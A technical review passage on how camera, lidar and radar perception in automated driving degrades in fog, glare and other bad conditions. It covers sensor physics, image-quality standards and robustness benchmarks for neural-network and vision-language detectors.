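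Where the SNR dips to 30 dB, an object that differs from its background by 5% has a single-pixel SNR of about 1.6, compared with more than 5 just below the brightness at which the sensor switches. A dark van against a bright sky would still be visible, but a faint outline in sunlit fog might not be if the fog has that brightness.

A wide dynamic range also makes automatic exposure less important. An ordinary camera sets its exposure from earlier frames, so the first images after a tunnel are too bright. If the exposure takes ten frames to adjust at 45 frames a second, a car at 108 km/h travels nearly 7 metres before the image is usable. Innocent and colleagues say that with 150 dB the exposure can stay fixed in most practical situations, which removes this delay.

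Shortening the exposure to avoid saturation can cause another abrupt failure, in which a lit LED looks switched off. Many tail lights and traffic signs use LEDs that flash too quickly for people to notice, and an exposure of less than a millisecond can fall between two flashes. The 10-millisecond exposure in the onsemi sensor is long enough to catch at least one flash. But longer exposures blur moving objects. The engineer Gabriel Bowers described this trade-off to AutoSens for older sensors that read three or four exposures in turn.

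### Scattered light and photon counting

Flare is unwanted light that reaches the sensor after reflection or scattering. The part that spreads over the image as a haze is called veiling glare, and it limits a camera before the sensor does. Suppose the shaded back of a car is 10,000 times darker than the sky, and the lens and windscreen spread a haze one thousandth as bright as the sky over the whole image. The pixels showing the car then receive ten times as much light from the haze as from the car, and the car's contrast with an even darker shadow falls to one eleventh. The image that falls on the sensor spans only about 60 dB, so a 150 dB sensor does not make the car any clearer. The SNR declines smoothly as the haze grows, but the haze can appear within a frame or two when the car carrying the camera leaves a building's shadow and the sun hits its dusty windscreen.

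Photon-counting sensors such as single-photon avalanche diodes (SPADs) have almost no read noise, because one photon sets off an electrical pulse large enough to count directly. Reducing r from 2 to 0 raises the SNR of a one-electron signal from 0.45 to 1.0, but that of a 100-electron signal only from 9.8 to 10. If 9,000 electrons of stray light are added to the 100-electron signal, the SNR is 1.05 either way. A photon scattered by dust on the windscreen triggers the same pulse as one that came straight from the bumper, so the two can't be distinguished in the count. This applies to any passive camera described as counting photons, including Tesla's.

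A SPAD also saturates differently. After each detection, it cannot respond for a short period called its dead time. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) models the chance that one element detects something in a short time interval as 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number of photons that reach it. The chance is 63% for m = 1, 95% for m = 3 and 99.8% for m = 6. Doubling the light from m = 3 to m = 6 raises the count by only 5%. Differences in bright areas therefore shrink gradually, with no sharp limit, until the count is almost useless.

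### The IEEE measures of camera quality

Until recently the car industry had no common way to report these losses. In March 2025 the engineering association IEEE published P2020, its standard for automotive image quality (IEEE, 2025). Image Engineering, a test equipment maker that helped write the standard, says it includes measures of noise, flare, flicker, sharpness, geometry, dynamic range and several kinds of contrast.

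The best-known contrast measure began as contrast detection probability (CDP), which *Detection Probabilities* (Geese, Seger and Paolillo, 2018) proposed for automated-vehicle sensors. A tester shows the camera two patches of known brightness many times and records how often the measured contrast falls within a set tolerance of the true contrast. According to Image Engineering's *Image Quality Factors*, the same test works for a lens, a sensor or a windscreen, so engineers can compare how much each part contributes.

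Image Engineering notes that the measure is now called contrast transfer accuracy. The new name fits better because the score isn't the chance of detecting an object. For example, if two patches read 100 and 150, their contrast is 50%, and a tolerance of half the true value puts the lower limit at 25%. Adding 100 units of stray light raises the readings to 200 and 250, which lowers the contrast to exactly 25%. In a camera with little noise, the score would be close to 100% at 90 units of stray light and close to zero at 110, even though the 50-unit difference between the patches would still be easy to detect. A sudden drop in this score can therefore come from the tolerance rather than from any loss that would affect detection.

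Noise makes the score fall more gradually. In an example from the documentation of Imatest, a maker of test software, the score falls from 1 to 0.038 over 20 pairs of patches. The steepest part of the fall, from 0.73 to 0.29, is spread over four pairs.

Jenkin (2019), in *Comparison of Detectability Index and Contrast Detection Probability*, compared contrast detection probability (CDP) with the performance of a matched filter, the ideal detector for a known signal. CDP could give a first rough ranking of cameras, but it was fairly insensitive and did not follow the matched filter's performance for targets darker than their background, such as the shaded back of a car under a low sun. Jenkin (2021), in *Contrast Signal to Noise Ratio*, found that the contrast signal-to-noise ratio, which is the difference between two patches divided by the noise in that difference, still carries information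 where CDP has reached its limit. The published standard includes both measures. The contrast signal-to-noise ratio looks more useful for locating a drop in detection because it is closely related to the detectability index, d′.

### Lidar in fog and sunlight

A lidar's echo from a surface that fills the laser beam weakens with the square of the distance R. In fog it also weakens on the way out and on the way back, so the returning power is proportional to

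e^(−2αR)/R²,

where α is the fog's extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength. With an α of 0.03 per metre, roughly that of the earlier fog example, 5% of the light survives the round trip to an object at 50 metres and 0.25% the trip to one at 100. Doubling the distance from 50 to 100 metres cuts the echo to a quarter in clear air and to about an eightieth in this fog.

The droplets' echoes, mostly from close to the sensor, can then cause the wrong-peak error described earlier. In the lidar simulation for *FogDrive*, the point that a single laser beam records for an object stays in place but gradually loses intensity until the fog's echo is stronger than the object's. The point then jumps to a false position near the car, so the beam suddenly loses the object.

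*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019, first presented in 2018) set the pattern for later work. It compared two Velodyne and two Ibeo lidars in a fog chamber at Clermont-Ferrand, France. A person carried a half-metre panel with 90% reflectivity away from the sensors until each stopped detecting it. With visibility below 40 metres, all four stopped detecting the panel at less than 25 metres, whereas Velodyne specifies a range of 120 metres for its two models with a bright target in clear air. With the braking assumed in the earlier stopping example, a car could stop within 25 metres only from about 52 km/h or less. Bijelic and colleagues regard their measured distances as an upper bound because the panel was wet and faced the sensors squarely.

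Adjusting the sensors extended their range by only a few metres. Reading the last echo instead of the strongest barely changed the distance at which the panel disappeared. One Velodyne model set its laser power automatically, and in fog it used on average only level 5 of 7. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that strong echoes from nearby droplets kept the automatic control from raising the power. If so, the lower power further weakened the panel's echo, which the fog had already weakened.

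In a more recent experiment, Ikeda and colleagues placed one to three vehicles 10–20 metres from a photon-counting lidar in a car park and blew artificial fog between the lidar and the vehicles. They recorded 7,527 frames, each with the number of photons received in every nanosecond. Commercial lidars discard these counts after picking out a few peaks. The team grouped the recordings by how much the fog had weakened the vehicle's echo, and checked how often this echo was among the strongest peaks.

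| Share of the vehicle's echo left in fog | Among the two strongest peaks | Among the three strongest peaks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 79.7% | 87.1% |
| 40–70% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| Under 40% | 25.5% | 34.9% |

In the worst group, a lidar that reports only the strongest peak would have placed the point on the vehicle for 11.6% of the beams. Much of this loss occurs because the fog echo is stronger than the vehicle echo, which may still be present in the raw signal. Photon counting further weakens the measured vehicle echo, because elements that a fog echo has just triggered are in their dead time and fewer remain to detect the vehicle a few nanoseconds later.

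Over all beams, though, the table shows a decline rather than a collapse. At the sensor's resolution, a car 15 metres away intercepts nearly 8,000 beams, so even 11.6% leaves about 900 points. Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published detection results, so it is unknown whether a detector would still recognise a car from those points. Their vehicles were also very close. For some vehicle echoes, the foggy recording showed no peak at all and they used a fog-free recording to assign the echo, so software could not recover every missing point.

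Outdoor measurements show a sharper drop at longer range. Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, left three lidars on an airfield in Darmstadt for six months, facing boards of 50% reflectivity at 50, 58 and 66 metres. As visibility worsened, the detection rate of all three lidars fell slightly, then sharply at around 2,000 metres of visibility. The sharp drop came surprisingly early, since the exponential law predicts that such thin haze removes only about a fifth of the echo from 66 metres. The boards may have been close to the detection threshold even in clear air, or the fog in front of the lidars may have been denser than the reading. The fog sensor faced the other way and reported only once a minute, so the visibility at which the drop occurred is less certain than the drop itself.

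Results in the same experiment depended heavily on each maker's signal processing. One sensor began to report fog droplets as points when visibility fell below 2,500 metres, another below 800 metres, and the third almost never did. In rain, detection of the boards started to fall at about 10 mm an hour. One lidar lost all of them at about 50 mm an hour, while the other two kept detecting the nearer boards throughout. Makers also measure their stated ranges by different methods, as *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) points out, so a data sheet is a poor guide to which lidar will keep detecting objects longest as fog thickens.

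Sunlight affects a lidar much as stray light affects a camera, by adding photons that carry no information about distance. Linnhoff and colleagues found that general daylight did not affect the strength of echoes, but in direct sun two of the three sensors reported points in empty air. These false points lay in the direction of the sun, at distances spread over the sensors' whole range, and in one sensor they began suddenly once the brightness passed about 20,000 lux. They were confined to a small part of the view. In one sensor, 90% were within 3 degrees of the sun's centre, a patch about 5 metres across at 50 metres, enough to cover a car driving towards a low sun. The third lidar reported no false points, although it uses a similar wavelength, so this failure is avoidable. Linnhoff and colleagues counted false points and did not test whether the sun also hid real objects.

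A detector that works from lidar points adds its own threshold. In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) drove a car with two roof-mounted lidars towards a stationary vehicle in heavy fog on a test track. The detector first reported the vehicle at 27 to 47 metres. At times it missed the vehicle or reported a cluster of fog points as a vehicle, and its confidence scores did not indicate either error.

### What radar keeps and what it gives up

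Radar avoids most of this because of its wavelength. Fog droplets have radii of 0.01 to 15 micrometres, according to *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025). The larger droplets are bigger than the 0.9-micrometre wavelength of a typical lidar and scatter its light strongly. A car radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of the droplets, so its waves pass them with little loss. Sunlight hardly disturbs a car radar either, because the sun emits very little at this wavelength.

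*A 94 GHz Millimeter-Wave Radar System for Remote Vehicle Height Measurement* gives the loss at 94 GHz as 0.4 dB per kilometre in clear air and about 3 dB per kilometre in moderate rain. The rain therefore weakens the radar echo from an object 100 metres away by about 0.6 dB, or 13% of its power, over the round trip. The example fog weakens a lidar echo by 26 dB over the same distance.

Such losses also have little effect on radar range. *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving* gives a range equation in which the maximum detection distance grows with the fourth root of the transmitted power and of the target's reflecting strength, so losing 13% of the power shortens the range by only about 3%. For the same reason, a radar can detect a pedestrian at about two thirds of the distance at which it can detect an ordinary car, even though the pedestrian returns only roughly a fifth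 of the power.

Direct radar measurements in fog exist mainly for frequencies other than the 77 GHz used in cars. In *Millimeter Wave High Resolution Radar Accuracy in Fog Conditions*, Golovachev, Etinger and colleagues (2018) filled an indoor space with artificial fog and measured it with a radar at 320–330 GHz, about four times the frequency of a car radar. The fog weakened the signal and also delayed it slightly, which shifts the measured distance. *Atmospheric and Fog Effects on Ultra-Wide Band Radar* explains that the loss of power makes distance readings noisier but does not affect the ability to separate two objects at different distances. Both effects are gradual, which supports the expectation that a 77 GHz radar degrades gently in fog, though neither paper tested one.

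Radar's long wavelength lets it pass through fog but also makes it worse at separating objects that are close together. The narrowest beam an antenna can form, in radians, is about the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.039 radians, or 2.2 degrees, which makes the beam 2 metres across at a distance of 50 metres and 4 metres across at 100. Ikeda and colleagues' lidar measures every 0.1 degrees, or every 9 centimetres at 50 metres. A pedestrian standing beside a parked car may therefore merge with it into one radar echo, in clear weather as well as in fog. Radar alone can separate the two if only one is moving, because their echoes then differ in frequency. If both are stationary, the car has to rely on its camera or lidar, which may not detect them in fog.

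## Tests on recorded images: artificial corruption and real weather

Test-bench measurements cover only the sensor's output, so researchers mostly use recordings to find out how much accuracy a trained network loses when the image gets worse. They take pictures in which people have already marked the objects, add noise, blur, fog or glare by computer, and run the network on the result. The correct answers stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the added corruption. Researchers can repeat the test at several strengths to get a degradation curve without waiting for real fog. However, artificial fog may affect a network differently from real fog, and the strengths often have no physical unit.

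### Corruption benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test of this kind. It applies fifteen corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and changed brightness, to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in which the task is to name the main object. Each corruption has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The rules discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to show how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

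Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + E_3,c + E_4,c + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + A_2,c + A_3,c + A_4,c + A_5,c),

where E_s,c is the network's error rate at severity s and A_s,c is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, as a percentage. A second version, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean photographs from every term, so it measures only the decline.

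Corruption error and relative corruption error can differ widely. Suppose that as fog thickens, AlexNet's error rises through 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%, and a newer network's through 30, 40, 55, 75 and 90%. The newer network's corruption error is 290/395, or 73%. On clean photographs AlexNet is wrong 43.5% of the time, and if the newer network is wrong 23.9% of the time, its relative corruption error is 96%. The newer network makes fewer errors at every level of fog, but it loses almost as much accuracy as AlexNet does.

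Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the error on clean photographs fell from 43.5% with AlexNet to 23.9% with ResNet-50, and the mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 100 to 76.7. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet under changed brightness, 66% as many in fog and 78% as many in snow. But several years of progress had not improved the relative mCE, which measures how much corruption raises the error above its level on clean images. If anything, the relative mCE had become slightly worse.

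Neither measure shows whether a failure is abrupt. A network with errors of 25, 25, 50, 95 and 95% has the same total, and therefore the same corruption error, as the newer network in the example, even though its performance collapses between the second and fourth levels.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to object detection. Their main score is the mean performance under corruption,

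mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P_c,s,

where P_c,s is the detector's average precision for corruption c at severity s. Dividing it by the score on clean images gives the relative performance under corruption, rPC. The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN, then a standard detector, on two sets of everyday photographs and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.

| Images | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) | Share kept (rPC) |
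|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Michaelis and colleagues point out that the street scenes contain many small objects, which may explain why the detector's score fell most there. The PASCAL score also allows a looser fit between the detector's box and the object, so the 60% isn't strictly comparable with the other two figures.

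Better detectors again lost about as many points as worse ones. On COCO, Faster R-CNN with a larger internal network fell from 41.3 to 23.4, and the best detector in the comparison fell from 50.6 to 32.7. Both lost about 18 points, the same as the basic version. Their rPC was higher, at 57% and 65%, only because the same loss is a smaller share of a higher score.

### People and networks on weakening images

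A network's curve is easier to judge when compared with a person's. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed people a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and asked them to pick one of 16 categories such as car, truck or dog. The noise cuts off further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Five or six people took part in most of the 12 experiments, which totalled 82,880 trials. Each experiment used a different distortion, many at seven or eight levels. Contrast, for example, went from 100% down to 1%.

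Changes of colour affected people and the three networks about equally. People did slightly better at low contrast, and clearly better with noise, blur and rotation. As the images degraded, the networks' accuracy fell rapidly and they began to favour certain answers. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle, while people's wrong answers stayed spread over the categories. In a driving system, badly degraded images may therefore produce the same wrong answer repeatedly instead of random ones, and a tracker that waits for three matching detections would not filter it out.

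The team then trained new networks on distorted images. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, so the images still contained enough information. But a network trained on random black and white pixels scored close to chance on uniform noise, which looks much the same to a person. Training on eight distortions at once did not help with the one left out, where accuracy was 11–14%, compared with 6% for guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on that distortion. A steep curve in these tests therefore often reflects unfamiliarity with the distortion more than a loss of signal, so a network can perform far below the upper limit given by detection theory.

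Three years later much of the gap in accuracy had closed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or beat people on most sets. More training data helped most. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, outperformed people by a large margin overall, though people were still ahead on five sets, including blurred images. The 200-millisecond viewing limit also matters here, because a driver can watch a moving car for several seconds.

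A person and a model can be equally accurate but fail on different images. The researchers therefore calculated how much more often the two are both right or both wrong than they would be by chance. If each is right 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of the images by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 84%, they exceed chance by 16 points out of a possible 32, which gives an error consistency of 0.5. By this measure, people's errors resembled other people's, and most models' errors resembled those of other models, even ones with very different designs. A few models trained on very large datasets came closer to people on some of the image sets.

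If the same holds on the road, a second network using the same camera image is a weak backup, because it will tend to miss the same car. A person is a better backup, but a driver who can see the car ahead clearly can't assume the system has detected it.

### How the severity scale and averaging shape a curve

The five severity levels of ImageNet-C are ordinal. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but not necessarily by as much as level 3 is worse than level 2, and level 3 snow need not be as bad as level 3 fog. The slope of a curve plotting performance against severity therefore depends on how the levels were chosen. A gradual decline looks abrupt if one step between levels covers a wide range of conditions, and dividing an abrupt decline among several levels can hide it.

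Test results on Foggy Cityscapes illustrate this. The dataset adds computer-generated fog to the Cityscapes street scenes at three values of the extinction coefficient β. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear images only, then tested it on the foggy ones. Visibility in the table is calculated as 3/β, as in the earlier fog example.

| β per metre | Visibility | Average precision | Points lost since the row above |
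|---|---|---|---|
| no added fog | – | 36.4 | – |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 30.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 25.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 18.7 | 6.4 |

The decline is nearly a straight line when plotted by row. It flattens when plotted against β, because the last step is twice as wide as the others and the detector loses 3.2 points per 0.005 across it. It steepens when plotted against visibility, from 1.7 points per 100 metres between 600 and 300 metres to 4.3 between 300 and 150. All three plots are correct, but someone who sees only one could describe the same detector as declining linearly, levelling off or approaching collapse.

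No step in the table removes more than about a quarter of the remaining score, so this counts as graceful degradation by the definition used here. But the thickest fog tested has a visibility of 150 metres. In the earlier calculation, detection of a car 50 metres ahead dropped from 99% to 24% as visibility fell from 125 to 79 metres, so this test doesn't include the thicker fog in which such a drop might occur.

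A measure of how much the image has changed would be a poor replacement for the levels. Michaelis and colleagues found that the detector kept somewhat more of its performance under corruptions that changed the pixels more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness alter every pixel but leave the outlines of objects recognisable, whereas scattered wrong pixels change little of the image but greatly impair detection. A standard measure of perceived image quality also predicted the loss only weakly (0.48). Physical quantities such as β or the angle of the sun at least mean the same thing in different tests. Williams proposes models that predict the probability of detection from such quantities and the state of the camera and the target.

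Averaging can hide abrupt losses even on a well-chosen scale. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Ullman and colleagues that looked at single pictures instead of averages. The researchers cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution in small steps until more than half of the participants failed to recognise the object. At that step, the share who recognised it fell by 71 percentage points on average, while computer vision algorithms lost only 14 points on the same pictures.

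That difference depends partly on how the researchers chose the pictures. They searched for the step at which people failed, so they were bound to find steep drops for people. When other researchers chose pictures by where a network failed, the network showed a fairly large drop and people a small one. Both people and networks can therefore show a sudden drop on a single image.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built a test that comes closer to following one object. ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames that change slightly from one to the next, and measures how often the network's answer changes between neighbouring frames. The networks of the time changed their answers surprisingly often, which accuracy alone does not reveal. If one detector misses every tenth car in all frames and another misses every car in one frame out of ten, both find 90% of the cars.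 A tracker that tolerates a few missed frames would bridge most of the second detector's gaps, but it would never track the cars that the first one misses.

### Flat curves in driving models that answer questions

Some newer driving research uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can describe a scene, predict what other vehicles will do and suggest an action in text. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, a benchmark that tests how well these models work on corrupted images. It contains 19,200 frames, 20,498 question-answer pairs and 15 types of corruption, including darkness, fog, snow, rain, water on the lens and saturated images. The team tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and two models made for driving.

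GPT-4o appeared robust to image corruption on questions about how nearby objects are moving, scoring 35.4 with clean images and an average of 35.3 with corrupted ones. Most of the other models' scores also changed little. People's scores fell by about a fifth, so the corruptions did make the task harder.

The researchers then replaced the images with black ones. The table gives the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on the same topic. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%.

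| | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o did as well with a black image as with a clear one. Its curve is flat because its answers to these questions depend little on the image. Each question gives the camera and the object's position in the picture, which is often enough for a plausible guess. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues took their questions, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own future movement were "going straight". They rebalanced the answers, but the hints in the wording remained. Another model, LLaVA-1.5, answered "going ahead" under every corruption.

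The larger Qwen2-VL model depends much more on its input. It scored below chance on black images, possibly because it sometimes declined to answer, which would be the right response. When the question mentioned the corruption, some models replied that they could not tell, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 points in fog and 13 in darkness. Such replies can lower accuracy but may be safer than confident guesses.

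All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the models of 2026, but the black-image check also applies to newer models. A model that answers questions scores well above zero even with black images, and without knowing that score, one can't tell whether the model is robust or is answering without using the image. The check is much less necessary for an ordinary object detector, which has to place a box around each object and would score close to zero with a black image.

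### Recordings in real glare and bad weather

GLARE, a set of American traffic signs filmed in sun glare, seems to offer the measurement that artificial images cannot. To build it, Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) went through about 40 hours of dashcam footage from the Orlando area and kept 18 minutes in which glare and a sign appeared together, which gave 2,157 labelled images. They then tested several detectors on the glare images. The average mAP was 19.4 after training on LISA, an older American set without strong glare, 39.6 after training on GLARE, and 42.3 after training on both.

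The three figures show how much familiarity with the test conditions helps. The drop from 42.3 to 19.4 does not measure the loss caused by glare, because all three figures come from images with glare. The two sets also differ in their cameras, roads and mix of signs. Measuring the loss from glare itself would require footage of the same signs from the same camera without the sun. Gray and colleagues mention a 29% drop in average precision on another set of signs, CURE-TSD-Real, but its bad conditions are simulated.

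The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found that most of the glare in the images is in the sky and not on the signs. It also found that each image has only one labelled sign, although many show several, and that the choice of sign can change between neighbouring frames. If a detector correctly finds an unlabelled sign, the scoring counts it as a false detection. This would lower all three scores, so even 42.3 may understate what the detectors can do.

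Other work on glare tests whether software can find the glare, which is a job for a degradation monitor, rather than how many vehicles or markings a detector misses because of it. Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues (2019) released *WoodScape*, a set of street images from four fisheye cameras around a car. According to the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), Yahiaoui and colleagues used WoodScape images that show the sun in the sky, glare on dry roads and shiny surfaces, and lane markings hidden by reflections from a wet road. Their software looks for bright patches of a suitable shape, and they also trained a network to find glare. *Robust Glare Detection* (Esfahani, 2021) has the same aim, and notes that glare looks different from camera to camera because it depends on shutter speed and exposure. How much a detector misses in glare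 therefore probably depends on the camera too.

*ACDC* (2021) provides street images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, in which people have labelled every pixel, including those in degraded areas. Networks are scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the network and the label agree on a class divided by the area that either assigns to it. The best network reached 75.0%, while the same method scored 80.4% on Cityscapes. This loss of only 5.4 points applies to networks that had bad-weather images to learn from. Most methods for adapting a network to bad weather without labelled examples brought marginal gains at best.

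IoU also gives small objects little weight. A car at 10 metres covers 25 times as many pixels as the same car at 50 metres. If an image contains one car at each distance and the network misses the distant one, it still labels 96% of the car pixels correctly, even though the distant car matters more when driving at motorway speed.

The dataset of *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) includes radar, lidar and two kinds of infrared camera as well as ordinary images. In the paper's main result, a new way of combining the sensors improved average precision by more than 8% over earlier methods in hard scenes, in clear weather as well as in fog and snow. This compares methods in the same weather and does not measure how much any method's precision drops as the weather gets worse.

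### Whether artificial corruption predicts the real loss

Michaelis and colleagues tested whether results from artificial corruption carry over to real weather. They used BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 driving videos labelled by weather and time of day. They trained Faster R-CNN on images from clear weather and tested it on images from rain and snow, then trained it on daytime images and tested it on night images. They compared training on ordinary images, on "stylised" versions repainted with the textures of random paintings to make the network rely less on texture, and on both.

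| Training images | Cityscapes, 15 artificial corruptions | Real, clear | Real, rain | Real, snow | Real, day | Real, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| Stylised | 14.7 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 17.2 | 27.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |

Michaelis and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts performance in natural conditions, and training on both ordinary and stylised images did perform best in rain, in snow and at night. But it raised the score over ordinary training by less than 3% in real snow and less than 5% at night, compared with 41% on the artificial corruptions. Training on stylised images alone scored higher than ordinary training on the artificial street scenes, but well below it on all the real recordings. The order on the corrupted COCO photographs does match the real recordings, so the benchmark's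 ability to predict real performance depends on which images are corrupted.

The losses don't match either. With ordinary training, the detector kept a third of its score on the corrupted street scenes, but 99% in real rain, 85% in snow and 72% at night. This is partly because the artificial average includes noise, blur and pixelation, which have little to do with weather, and partly because the real weather was often mild. Many images labelled as rainy show only a wet road. Two of the three detectors scored slightly higher in rain than in clear weather, probably because the rainy images were of slightly easier scenes. Each group shows different streets, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence of the weather's effect.

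Michaelis and colleagues offer Foggy Cityscapes as a third test of real-world distortions, but its fog is also computer-generated. Training on both kinds of image raised the score in the densest fog from 18.7 to 26.2. The fog is more realistic than that in ImageNet-C because it thickens with distance, whereas ImageNet-C uses a random cloud pattern that covers near and far objects alike. The result shows that robustness to simple artificial corruption carries over to more realistic artificial fog, but not whether it carries over to real fog.

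The evidence supports using artificial corruption to find weaknesses and, with some caution, to choose between detectors, but not to predict how much performance will drop on the road. These real recordings don't show how steeply performance falls as conditions worsen, because labels such as "snowy" or "night" don't measure severity. That would require measuring visibility for each recording or, for glare, the sun's position and the share of saturated pixels.

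## Experiments on why neural networks lose accuracy smoothly or suddenly

Researchers have proposed several causes for a network's failure on degraded images that still contain enough information to recognise the object. Testing a proposed cause requires changing it alone and checking whether accuracy changes, because a quantity that only correlates with the error rate could be a side effect of the failure. Most of these experiments use networks that classify the main object in a photograph, not driving detectors. They also report averages over many images, which can hide the sudden loss of an individual car.

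### Reliance on fine detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different widths. Gradual changes in brightness, such as from road to sky, are low spatial frequencies, while fine texture and sharp edges are high ones. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the low frequencies. Random pixel noise alters all frequencies equally, but it damages the high ones most because natural images have little signal there.

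*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) first showed that a network can recognise objects from either broad patterns or fine detail alone. Networks trained on photographs reduced to their broadest patterns, which looked like blobs of colour, still named the object correctly more than 30% of the time. Accuracy reached 50% with only the finest detail, which people can hardly see.

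ResNet-50 was then trained with different filters and training images. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each version classified correctly, averaged over five severity levels for each corruption.

| Training | Clean | Pixel noise | Glass blur | Low contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 44.9 | 41.9 | 44.5 | 57.2 |
| Finest detail filtered out | 70.8 | 49.0 | 60.0 | 34.7 | 40.3 |
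| Broadest patterns filtered out | 75.0 | 39.8 | 34.6 | 49.1 | 64.6 |
| Noise added to training images | 74.3 | 69.6 | 52.2 | 35.8 | 47.4 |
| AutoAugment | 77.3 | 58.0 | 50.7 | 56.6 | 65.3 |

The two filters have opposite effects, which is good evidence that the frequencies a network uses help determine which corruptions harm it. But the effect depends on the images. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, filtering out the broadest patterns slightly lowered accuracy in fog instead of raising it.

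Training with added noise raised accuracy by 25 points under noise but lowered it by 10 in fog. If driving detectors behave the same way, an engineer who prepares one for noisy night images could make it worse in fog. AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of changes to the training images, avoided this trade-off and also improved accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes so that the network would not train on the test corruptions. However, the resulting network was less robust than an ordinary one at some frequencies.

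The frequencies in noise added to training images don't by themselves predict how the training will affect accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise that had the same average mix of frequencies as artificial fog, but the network's accuracy in fog fell.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
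| Training with fog-like noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The ordinary network lost 5 points over the first three steps and 16 in the last, while the other network declined from the start. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, because broad patterns carry most of the information in natural images.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute a related explanation from the same period, that networks recognise objects by texture instead of shape. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how each change affected accuracy. Convolutional networks, the type used in most of these experiments, relied mainly on local shape, such as small edges and parts. Modern designs and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. The result is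 compatible with the filter experiments, since small edges also consist largely of high frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its data, training and design. When they changed that sensitivity directly during training, accuracy on robustness tests improved. Reliance on fine detail is therefore a cause of lost accuracy, but its strength in a 2019 classifier is a poor guide to its strength in a current driving model.

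### Normalisation statistics from clear images

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, a step that keeps internal signals within a standard range. If z is the reading of one filter inside the network, the step computes

y = a·(z − μ)/σ + b,

where μ and σ are the filter's mean reading and standard deviation over the training images, and a and b are numbers that the network learns. The next step usually replaces negative values with zero. After training, μ and σ stay fixed, even if the weather changes.

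Suppose a filter responds to vertical edges, with μ = 0, σ = 8, a = 1 and b = −1. The edge of a car gives a reading of 24, so the filter passes on 24/8 − 1 = 2. Lower contrast shrinks the filter's readings in proportion.

| Contrast left | Reading at the car's edge | Passed on with stored σ | Passed on with re-estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.5 | 2 |
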